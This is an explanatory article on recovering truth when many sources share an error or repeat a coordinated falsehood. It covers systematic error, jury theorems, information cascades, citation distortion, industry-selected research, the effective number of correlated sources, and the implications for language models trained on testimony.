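# Recovering truth when many sources share the same error or coordinate falsehoods

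## What does it mean for many sources to be wrong together?

Sources such as people, documents and instruments often agree because they are right, but they can also agree on something false. They may share an error, which means that something common to several of them causes them to make the same mistake. Or one actor may have spread a coordinated falsehood by placing a false claim in many sources that look separate. Statisticians, philosophers, computer scientists and measurement specialists have all worked on telling these cases apart. They start from the idea that agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the sources would have disagreed if the claim were false.

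In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), the physicist Edwin T. Jaynes illustrates shared error with an old fable. Suppose each of a billion subjects can guess the height of the Emperor of China to within a metre. By the usual rule for averages, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average should miss the true height by about 1/√1,000,000,000 of a metre, or 0.03 millimetres. But hardly any of the subjects has ever seen the emperor. Their guesses come from a common picture that formed as they talked about him among themselves. The average is therefore a very precise estimate of the height in that picture, but it contains almost no information about his actual height.

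The rule for averages covers only one of two kinds of error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. Random error, in the JCGM's companion entry, is the part that varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next. Averaging lets the random parts cancel and does nothing to the systematic part. Jaynes put this roughly as

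error of the average = S ± R/√N

where S is the systematic error common to all the reports, R is the typical random error of a single report, and N is the number of reports. Take R = 1 and S = 1/3, in any unit. The average of ten reports then typically misses by something between 0.02 and 0.65, while the average of a million misses by 0.33 almost exactly. The ten may well land closer. Hence Jaynes's rule of thumb: unless one knows that the systematic error is less than about a third of the random error, one cannot be sure that a million values give a better average than ten.

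The systematic error S is dangerous because nobody can detect it from the reports alone. Random error is a guess's distance from the average that endless repetition would give, so we can estimate its size from the scatter of the guesses. Finding S, even with a billion guesses, requires an outside reference, such as the true value or a measurement standard with negligible uncertainty.

Jaynes also said that the guesses could be causally independent and still not be logically independent. In an online discussion, *On the importance of systematic biases in science*, one commenter objected that people who swap stories about the emperor are plainly not causally independent. (Jaynes may have meant only that interviewing one subject does not change what the next one answers.) A cleaner variant in the same discussion shows that sources can share an error without ever having been in contact. The same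 billion people are asked the height of the king of Samoa, about whom they have never talked and know nothing except that he is human. Presumably each will guess something near the height of an ordinary man, and S will be the difference between that height and the king's. Asking more people still cannot produce the missing information.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The corresponding result for yes-or-no questions is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority votes that still underlies most arguments for the wisdom of crowds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its modern form, which makes two assumptions. The competence assumption is that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is greater than one half. The independence assumption is that whether one voter is right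 doesn't affect the probability that another is. If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as voters are added (keeping the total odd to avoid ties) and approaches one.

Take 11 voters, each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are, so one adds up the chances of exactly six, exactly seven and so on to eleven:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k = 6 to 11, which comes to 0.753

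Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The votes are like independent tosses of a weighted coin, so as their number grows, the share that are correct settles near 60%, which is a majority.

Now suppose the voters all rely on the same evidence. On three questions in four the evidence is sound and each voter is right 70% of the time, while on the fourth it is misleading and each is right only 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), so Condorcet's competence assumption still holds, but the voters' errors are no longer independent. One voter's mistake makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others are wrong too. A majority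 of 11 voters is now right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if they were independent. Adding more voters can never raise this above 75%, because when the evidence is misleading, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Voters can make the same error even when they cast secret ballots. Secrecy stops them from influencing one another, but they may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer from the absence of influence that votes are statistically independent.

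Considering each kind of question separately makes the voters' errors independent, but the theorem's competence premise then fails for the questions with misleading evidence, where each voter is right only 30% of the time. In general, holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it harder to believe that voters do better than a coin toss in every remaining case. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated", proved a more modest theorem. A later formulation of it assumes independence given the common causes and requires only that voters' competence lie above one half by any given margin at least as often as it lies below by that margin. Under these conditions, large crowds do better than small ones but remain fallible, as in the example with the 75% ceiling.

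Sources are conditionally independent when, once the truth is fixed, one source's report gives no further information about another's. Fixing the truth matters because accurate sources tend to agree. Two good thermometers in the same garden agree nearly all the time because both respond to the temperature, which is no reason to distrust them. They fail to be conditionally independent if their readings still rise and fall together after allowing for the temperature.

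Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far sources err on the same items, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. For the voters with shared evidence, ρ is 0.125, which is the variance in their chance of being right across questions (0.03) divided by the variance of a single vote (0.24). This correlation is weak enough that an observer would need many checked answers to notice it, since any two of these voters are both right on 39% of questions, compared with 36% for two independent voters. Even so, it limits how much information a crowd of any size can provide. A formula converts ρ into an effective number of sources, which is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information.

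### Four ways to be wrong together

Shared errors have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. The emperor's subjects can supply an example of each.

Suppose an old song describes the emperor as a giant. Everyone has heard it, so everyone sincerely overestimates his height. This is a common misconception, a false belief that many sources share about one particular matter. The same people may judge their provincial governor's height well, so their record on governors would not reveal the error.

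A common bias is a shared tendency rather than a shared belief. If subjects add a few centimetres to any great man's height out of respect, they will overstate the governor's height as well as the emperor's. A bias is therefore easier to handle than a misconception, at least in principle, because someone can measure a few governors, work out the usual exaggeration and subtract it from the emperor's reported height.

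Sources can also agree because they copy. A traveller once glimpsed the emperor and wrote down a figure, and a thousand gazettes reprinted it. The figure may be right, but the gazettes carry only as much information as the traveller alone, and a reader who counts them as a thousand observations is mistaken. Tracing the copies back to their origin solves this problem. It would not correct errors caused by the song, because people who believe the song make their own guesses and don't copy anyone's figure.

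In deliberate coordination, the court picks a flattering number and has officials in every province announce it in their own words, so that a search for copied text finds little. The officials may report harvests and taxes honestly, so their general reliability is a poor guide to this claim. This is the only one of the four situations with an opponent who reacts, since the court can change its story when someone begins to test it.

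A real case can involve both coordinated falsehood and honest error. The song might have begun two centuries earlier as a false court announcement, which honest people came to believe and pass on.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a degree of belief. Its simplest version uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

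*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works through the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

Suppose a second positive result arrives. If the two tests are conditionally independent, the odds are multiplied by 3 again, giving 9:4, or 69%. If the second result is a photocopy of the first, it was certain to be positive whether or not the patient is sick, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3:4.

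The gap widens quickly as the number of reports grows. If the odds again start at 1:4 and each report is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, ten conditionally independent newspaper reports multiply the odds by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and raise them to about 15,000:1 in favour. Ten reprints of one agency story can look much the same on the page, but they multiply the odds by 3 only once, to 3:4.

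The difficulty is in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the sources would say what they say even if the claim were false. For a billion subjects who know the same song, that probability is close to 1. Estimating it requires knowing something about how the sources came to say what they do. Whether the reports alone could ever provide that knowledge is a separate question, which statisticians call identifiability.

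### Testimony, and models that learn from it

Outside philosophy, testimony mostly means what witnesses say in court, but philosophers use the word much more widely. The encyclopedia article *Testimony* includes lectures, broadcasts and newspapers, as well as one person telling another something face to face. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the boundary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several proposals. C. A. J. Coady required, among other things, that the speaker have the competence or authority to state the matter truly. Elizabeth Fricker placed no restriction on the subject matter or on what the speaker knows about it. The broad sense is more useful for studying shared error, because ignorant and lying sources are a large part of the problem. Testimony here means any statement by a person, document or model that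 something is so.

Non-testimonial evidence does not rest on anyone's say-so. Examples are measurements, experiments, computations that one actually runs, and machine-checked proofs. Such evidence can also be wrong (a ruler that is one per cent short misleads everyone who uses it), but repeating a falsehood does not change the ruler's length. The same fact can reach people as either kind of evidence. Someone who reads a thermometer has non-testimonial evidence of the temperature, while someone who reads the figure in a newspaper has testimony about a measurement.

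The distinction matters because testimony can't be fully verified with more testimony. If I ask Bill to confirm what Alice says, and Carly to confirm what Bill says, the chain either returns to Alice or never ends. Coady and others raised this objection to the view that a hearer needs independent grounds for thinking testimony generally reliable. They added that almost nobody has the time or means to verify much history, medicine or biology at first hand. They concluded that hearers may believe what they hear by default, unless they have reason to doubt it. That may be a sensible policy towards a stranger giving directions, but it doesn't settle how much more evidence ten agreeing strangers provide than one.

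A person can check some claims by going and looking, but this is harder for a world model learned from text. A world model is a system's learned representation of the world, which it uses to answer questions. Large language models acquire something like this as a by-product of being trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, because a model that has picked up facts about drug doses, for example, is better at predicting writing about them. But that writing consists almost entirely of testimony. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which discusses a proposed design called Scientist AI, argues that most real-world data outside formal science are best read as communication acts, meaning records that someone said something, whether or not it is true. The paper makes exceptions for direct measurements, executed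 computations and proven statements, but a scientific theory that reaches the system through a paper still counts as a communication act.

Jaynes's formula applies roughly to language models if the training text replaces the emperor's subjects. More documents shrink the random error, R/√N, but not the shared error, S. Training also reinforces popular falsehoods, because learning one helps a model predict other documents that repeat it. A system that can run programs or check proofs can avoid this problem for arithmetic and code, but a text-only model has to rely on what people wrote about the date of a battle or the side effects of a drug.

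## How do sources come to share an error?

A shared error often starts with one or two people. It spreads when others imitate their choices, cite their claims without checking, or read only the research that somebody with an interest has picked out for them. None of these routes needs a liar. (Contaminated instruments and state propaganda spread errors too, but in other ways.)

### Information cascades

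An information cascade can begin when people see what others chose but not why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. People decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new kind of seed, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue, such as the result of a small garden trial, that is right more often than not. Suppose it is right 60% of the time, as Condorcet's voters were.

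Ana decides first. She has only her clue, so she follows it. Suppose it is favourable and she plants.

Ben decides second and can infer Ana's clue from her choice. If his own clue is favourable too, he plants. If it is unfavourable, the two clues cancel and he tosses a coin.

Cleo decides third. She has seen both of them plant, but her own clue is unfavourable. Ana's clue must have been favourable, which multiplies the odds that the seed is good by 3/2. Ben's planting is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. He would plant 80% of the time if the seed were good and 70% of the time if it were bad, a likelihood ratio of 8/7. Cleo's own clue multiplies the odds by 2/3. Together:

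3/2 × 8/7 × 2/3 = 8/7

The odds still favour planting, so Cleo rightly ignores her clue. Dan, who comes fourth, knows that Cleo would have planted whatever her clue was, so her decision has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the photocopied medical test. Dan starts from the same odds as Cleo did, so he plants too, and so does everyone after him. After a thousand plantings, the only evidence behind them is still Ana's and Ben's, which gives odds of 12:7, or 63%.

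Two refusals start a cascade of rejection in the same way, and if the first two people disagree, the third decides as if first in the queue. When each person's clue is right 60% of the time, the queue ends up in the right cascade 63% of the time and in the wrong one 37% of the time, however long it is, because nearly everything its members know goes unused. By comparison, the majority among Condorcet's 101 independent voters was right 98% of the time.

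A long enough run of contrary clues would change people's minds if they could see one another's clues, but in a cascade the contrary ones stay private. Even so, a cascade is fragile because it rests on so little evidence. If somebody publishes one unfavourable test of the seed, no more reliable than a single garden trial, the public odds fall from 12:7 to 8:7, and the next person's own clue matters again.

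A cascade produces more agreement than people would reach by relying on their own clues. If those clues are right only 60% of the time, a hundred people deciding independently would almost never be unanimous. Someone who knows the order of decisions can also discard every choice made after the cascade began. But an observer who sees only the final tally and doesn't know how good the clues were can't tell a cascade from a hundred well-informed people.

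People aren't especially good at noticing whether the members of a group reached their answers independently. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) reviews experiments in which participants trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard each other's answers as when they had answered privately. Those experiments used coloured balls drawn from an urn, where nobody has a social reason to conform. Richardson and colleagues instead described an engineering team voting aloud on a design, sometimes with a popular member speaking first. Their participants recognised that public votes can differ from private beliefs, and trusted the consensus more when they thought it reflected what the team really believed. So people may be more alert to conformity for social reasons than to rational imitation, which is the harder case.

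Real groups don't behave quite like Ana's queue either. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had 606 people guess the majority colour in an urn over 20 rounds, with a new draw each round that matched the majority colour 60% of the time. People who saw only their own draws and the group's past guesses did better than people working alone. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, so the extra members' private information apparently went unused. When everyone could also see all the draws, larger groups did better than smaller ones.

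The same experiment also produced evidence in favour of imitation. Participants who saw everybody's draws and guesses did better than those who saw only the draws, even though the guesses added no new information about the urn. They relied on others mainly when the draws were nearly balanced, so they were probably using other people's guesses in place of their own counting. Agranov and colleagues also cite many earlier experiments in which people gave their private clues more weight than they should have. This tendency puts the individual at a disadvantage, but it reveals private information to others and so makes a pure cascade less likely.

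Sources can come to share an error even when they can check the claim. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) models people who can each pay for a test that might prove a claim true. A failed test is evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it, yet a single failure can start a cascade of rejection.

### Citation without checking

Scientists can be prone to this too, even though they publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, because a reason in a scientific paper is often a reference to another paper. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the references for one claim through the literature. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. At least 200 journal articles had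 described this as likely or as fact.

Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements about the claim and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. Greenberg then recorded the 675 citations behind those statements and classified each as supportive, neutral or critical. A second neurologist checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including every one with original data. Greenberg mapped the papers as points and the citations as arrows. The map contained 220,609 citation paths (chains that lead from one paper to the next), and all but 56 supported the claim.

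Those chains led back to very little data. Four heavily cited papers, all from one laboratory, reported finding the molecules in patients' muscle, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

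Greenberg called this citation bias and named two further distortions. Amplification is the growth of support through papers that contain no data on the claim. Four review articles from a single research group carried 95% of citation paths. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, but the number of paths grew 777-fold, because each new citation of a review adds a path for every path already leading from that review. Invention is the creation of facts by citation. Several papers stated that the protein builds up before other damage appears, and cited work that had only hypothesized this. Three others cited a study as confirming the claim, although the study had found none of the protein in three of its five patients. Within ten years those three citations had produced 7,848 supportive paths.

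Greenberg's study shows that the claim's standing depended on selective citing, but not that the claim was false, because the study included no experiments on muscle. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary results then available, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. Greenberg thought the belief was "possibly" an information cascade, with many authors unaware of the critical data. Authors also had an incentive to present the claim as established, because funders want proposals that build on established findings. Eight of the nine successful grant applications that Greenberg obtained contained citation bias or invention.

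We can't tell from one claim how common this is, but similar patterns have turned up elsewhere. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that studies finding harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies that found no harm. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another freely but cited an article questioning the operation only twice.

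*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) is the largest recent study of how claims change as papers cite them. It matched 13 million citing sentences with the closest claims in the papers they cited, and used a trained model to score each match from 1 to 5. It then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same original claim. Papers that also cited an intermediary, which had itself cited the original, described the original less faithfully on average, especially if the intermediary's account was poor. The average difference was only 0.06 points, and citing an intermediary doesn't prove that anyone relied on it. Still, small losses can matter when many papers repeat a claim from one another. Chen and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter on the low rate of addiction among hospital patients given opioids. By 2017 more than 600 publications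 had cited it, and fewer than a fifth of them mentioned the hospital setting.

Copying is easiest to detect when the copied text contains a mistake. Chen and colleagues report an earlier estimate that authors copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. The estimate was based on how misprints spread through physics bibliographies. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same invalid reference in 16 papers at three artificial intelligence conferences, and traced another error from a prominent paper into later ones. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared four major venues in 2021 and 2025. It found at least one reference to a nonexistent work in every 2025 proceedings, with up to 6% of papers affected at some venues. The papers' authors clearly hadn't read the works they cited, though nobody can prove that a language model invented the references.

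A copied misprint doesn't prove that an author didn't read the paper, since the author may have read it and still copied the reference. Copying a correct reference to an unread paper leaves no trace, so an observer then has to follow the citations back to the data, as Greenberg did.

### Selection by a funder

The tobacco industry's campaign showed how a selection of true findings can mislead. In 1953 researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers. That December the heads of six American tobacco companies, working with a public relations firm, agreed to counter such research with other research. In 1954 they set up a research committee under a prominent geneticist and sent a pamphlet stressing favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease, so the campaign was not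 honest. But it also used honest work. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly tied lung cancer to asbestos, a true finding that helped draw attention away from cigarettes.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a model to test whether a propaganda campaign could work without any false results. In the model, a new treatment is slightly better than an old one that succeeds half the time, but scientists don't know whether it is better or worse. Those who favour the new treatment test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical and run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but forwards only those in which the new treatment did badly.

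Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients per round. By chance, fewer than five patients recover in about 26% of such studies, so around five studies per round point the wrong way. The paper's formulas for average behaviour give the effect on a policy maker who hears directly from ten of the scientists. An average study multiplies the odds on the truth by 1.22, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 7. But an average wrong-way study multiplies the odds by 0.55, and the five or so that the propagandist shares divide them by about 24. Together, the two sets of studies cut the policy maker's odds on the truth to about a third of their previous value each round, while the scientists are converging on the right answer. The policy maker would have to hear from about 16 of the 20 scientists to break even.

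Some results count twice in this calculation because both a scientist and the propagandist report them. Weatherall and colleagues also ran the model without double counting and found a similar but weaker effect.

Larger studies are the best protection. With 100 patients per study, about 13% point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand do. Hiring more scientists doesn't generally help if policy makers still listen to the same number of them, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

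A company can also run its own studies and publish only the ones it likes. This works best when the studies are as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 one-patient studies, publish the 450 or so failures and shelve the rest. But this is expensive and invites suspicion. Weatherall and colleagues found that forwarding other people's work is often more effective, especially in a large field with a hard problem. Even a well-meaning journalist can have a similar but milder effect. When the journalist in the model reported one study from each side every round, policy makers still tended towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen every study.

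The model can't show that selection delayed action on smoking. The historical record is better evidence on that question. The model also assumes that policy makers treat the studies forwarded to them as a fair sample. A reader who suspected selection would ask how many studies the propagandist had left out.

Each study the propagandist forwards is genuine, so examining the studies individually won't reveal the selection. Someone with a full list could see that the propagandist had forwarded only five of 20 studies, all favoring the same side. Without a list, uniform results can still be a clue. Even if the new treatment were the worse one, with a 45% success rate, only about half of ten-patient studies reported without selection would show fewer than five recoveries. Ten such results in a row from one source would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. A careful propagandist can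 hide this pattern by including a few contrary results. The researcher Oostrom has proposed requiring publication of all drug trial results because nobody knows how many trials remain unpublished, according to Drug Discovery News.

Funders can also choose which scientists to fund, which is harder to detect. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Companies funded the faster method. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects, they cancelled his contracts. The researchers they kept funding published a lot, wrote textbooks and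 sat on advisory panels, and their measure became the default. In 1989 a randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs dramatically increased the number of deaths. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment, which is better (50% success against 45%). Each measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better to some than to others. Occasionally a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who adopts the method of someone already there, most likely someone productive. A company funds more trials for anyone whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin. The money doesn't directly change anyone's opinion, but the funded researchers produce more of the data and pass their methods on to more of the newcomers, and even modest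 funding makes the group less likely to reach the truth. Varied methods are a risk in this model even without a company, but if everyone measured success the same way, the company could not favor some methods over others.

Independent funding can make the problem worse, because a public agency that rewards the most productive researchers ends up favouring those whom industry funding has already made productive. In the simulations, public funding helped only when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

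An audit for corruption would have missed this error, because Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money. By 1986, comparing funded with unfunded studies would not have helped much either, because researchers without industry support were using the same measure. An observer could have seen that the results differed by method, with the drugs doing well in studies of heartbeats and badly in studies of deaths. That difference would no longer have been visible if everyone had stopped counting deaths.

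## How much does one more agreeing source add?

Ten cardiologists who all judged drugs by their effect on the heartbeat supplied less evidence than ten independent cardiologists would have, but presumably more than a single cardiologist. When sources report numbers and every pair has equally correlated errors, a short calculation shows how much evidence they supply together.

Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity. Each source's error has variance σ² (its square averages σ² over many questions), and the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and therefore divides its variance by n²:

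variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, this is σ²/n, the usual rule for averages. If ρ is 1, it is σ², so n sources are no better than one. For values in between, we can rearrange the result as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. This is Jaynes's formula again, where ρσ² is the square of the typical systematic error S, which averaging does not reduce, and (1 − ρ)σ² is the square of the random error R.

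The average of m independent sources has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.1, a thousand sources are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent ones. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes. In Jaynes's example, R was 1 and S was 1/3. If 1/3 is the typical size of S, ρ is exactly 0.1, and the million values were equivalent to about ten independent ones.

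| Error correlation ρ | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a weak correlation between sources matters when there are many of them, and a reader who sees only a count of agreeing sources cannot detect it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes this point about scientific reports that list how many positive results a search produced. The same formula is now common in work on AI, where *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates that nine models acting as judges provide about two effective votes.

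The classic treatment is Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They studied sources whose errors follow a joint distribution, mainly the multivariate normal, and derived upper bounds, which they called "remarkably low", on how precise the combined information can be. They also found that even an unlimited supply of dependent sources can be worth considerably less to a decision-maker than knowing the answer. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein described the contribution of an additional correlated expert as "usually very little".

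Economic forecasts are a good test because we eventually learn what growth and inflation were. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) fits the formula to a survey of American professional forecasters from 1968 to 2023. For forecasts one quarter ahead, it estimates ρ at 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation. About 40 forecasters now take part, and by the formula they are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Averaging five forecasts cuts the mean squared error of a single one by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen cuts it by 18% and 39%, so the last ten add little. A ρ of 0.80 limits the value of averaging whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that the forecasters copied one another or shared a misconception, because some of the shared error must come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

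Formal tests rejected the assumption that all pairs of forecasters are equally correlated, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still gives the average performance of groups of any size if one uses the average variance and the average covariance. Suppose five of ten gazettes copied one traveller and the other five copied another, and the travellers are equally accurate and err independently. Of the 45 pairs of gazettes, 20 have identical errors and 25 have unrelated errors, so the average correlation is 4/9 and the formula gives 10/(1 + 9 × 4/9) = 2.

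How much an eleventh gazette adds depends on whose report it copied. If it copied the first traveller's, the effective number drops slightly, to 1.98, because a plain average now gives that report more weight. If it copied a third traveller's, the number rises to 2.4, or to 3 for a reader who knows which traveller each gazette copied and averages over travellers instead of gazettes.

### When a large majority stays wrong

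For yes-or-no questions, the formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but a majority vote depends only on whether that share is above one half. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, assumes that votes are independent once the voters' shared circumstances, such as their evidence or training, are fixed. As the group grows, the majority then becomes almost certain to be right if those circumstances give each voter a better than even chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong if they give a worse one. So the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability of circumstances that give voters a worse than even chance (leaving aside those in which the chance is exactly even). For the voters whose evidence misled them on every fourth question, that probability is 25%, which is why their accuracy has a 75% ceiling.

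If correlated errors never push members' accuracy below chance on any question, they only slow the group's approach to the truth as it grows. In a second hypothetical jury, each member is also right 60% of the time overall. On 3 questions in 19, the evidence is so plain that every member is right, and on the other 16 each is right 52.5% of the time. The error correlation is 0.125, the same as in the first jury. With 101 members, the second jury's majority is right 74% of the time and the first's 75%. With 1,001 members, the second jury's majority is right 95% of the time, while the first's is still at 75%.

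The second jury keeps improving as it grows because 52.5% is still a majority. With enough members, chance fluctuations in the vote become smaller than the 2.5-point margin. The jury needs about 1,600 members to be right 98% of the time, compared with 101 for a jury of independent voters.

Both juries have the same ρ, so both have a ceiling of eight effective voters. The effective number measures how tightly the vote share clusters around its long-run average, but not whether the share ever falls below one half. To find that out, one has to know the worst circumstances, which may be rare.

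Some models settle the question by assumption. In Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, each voter's judgement combines a shared part and a private part, both normally distributed. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so the shared part will occasionally be bad enough to drag everyone below chance, and any positive correlation leaves some error that numbers can't remove. For voters who are individually right with probability p, the error of an infinitely large majority is

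Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgements, which is higher than the correlation between the resulting votes. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the remaining error is 0.4% at ρ = 0.1 and 12% at ρ = 0.5, compared with 20% for a single voter. Those figures are only as good as the assumption about the shared part. The second jury would have no such floor, despite its correlated votes.

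### When unanimity weakens a case

So far an extra agreeing source has at worst added almost nothing. It can also make a claim less probable.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a number of sources all affirm it. With probability 0.95 they are independent and each is right 80% of the time. With probability 0.05 they all repeat one report, which is right half the time. The probability that all n sources affirm the claim is then

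if the claim is true: 0.95 × 0.8^n + 0.05 × 0.5

if the claim is false: 0.95 × 0.2^n + 0.05 × 0.5

Because the prior odds are even, the probability that the claim is true is the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

| Sources, all affirming | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that they repeat one report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 7% |
| 4 | 94% | 11% |
| 10 | 84% | 33% |
| 20 | 59% | 82% |

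The first few sources help because copying is unlikely to begin with, and independent sources would rarely all be wrong. But even when a claim is true, four independent sources that are each 80% accurate all agree on it only 41% of the time, ten do so 11% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. Sources that repeat one report always agree, so as the unanimous group grows, copying becomes the likelier explanation. The probability that the claim is true then falls towards 50%, which is what it would be based on the single report alone.

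Any disagreement would rule out copying in this example. Six sources for the claim and four against therefore give odds of 16 to 1 that it is true, or 94%, which is higher than if all ten agreed. Nine for and one against give more than 99.99%.

Another agreeing source can make a claim less likely, but that isn't a reason to avoid asking more sources. After ten have agreed, the claim has an 84% probability of being true. An eleventh has an 87% chance of agreeing too, which would lower the probability to 81%, and a 13% chance of dissenting, which would raise it to nearly 100% by showing that the other ten weren't merely repeating a report. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes still average 84%. Oddly, a source can therefore support a claim by denying it, and a careful opponent could exploit this by arranging for one source to dissent.

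*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to police identity parades, using error rates from an experiment with staged crimes. Witnesses in that experiment identified the culprit 52% of the time when the culprit was in the parade. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still chose somebody. If those choices are spread evenly over six people, an innocent suspect has a 13% chance of being identified.

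Gunn and colleagues then added a hidden failure. In 1% of parades, something draws every witness to the suspect, who might be the only person in the line resembling the description. Each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability to about 94%. This is the peak, so no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. The probability falls to about 59% with ten witnesses and about 52% with thirteen, the number in the paper's introductory example. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten are still weaker evidence than three.

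In the model, a parade is either perfectly fair or severely biased, the bias affects all the witnesses or none, and the witnesses otherwise judge independently. The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If the same 1% chance of bias applied to each witness separately, each identification would still multiply the odds of guilt by about 3.7, and ten would put them at roughly half a million to one. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that police might run the procedure properly for only some witnesses. They also recognise that real bias comes in degrees, but had too little data to model this.

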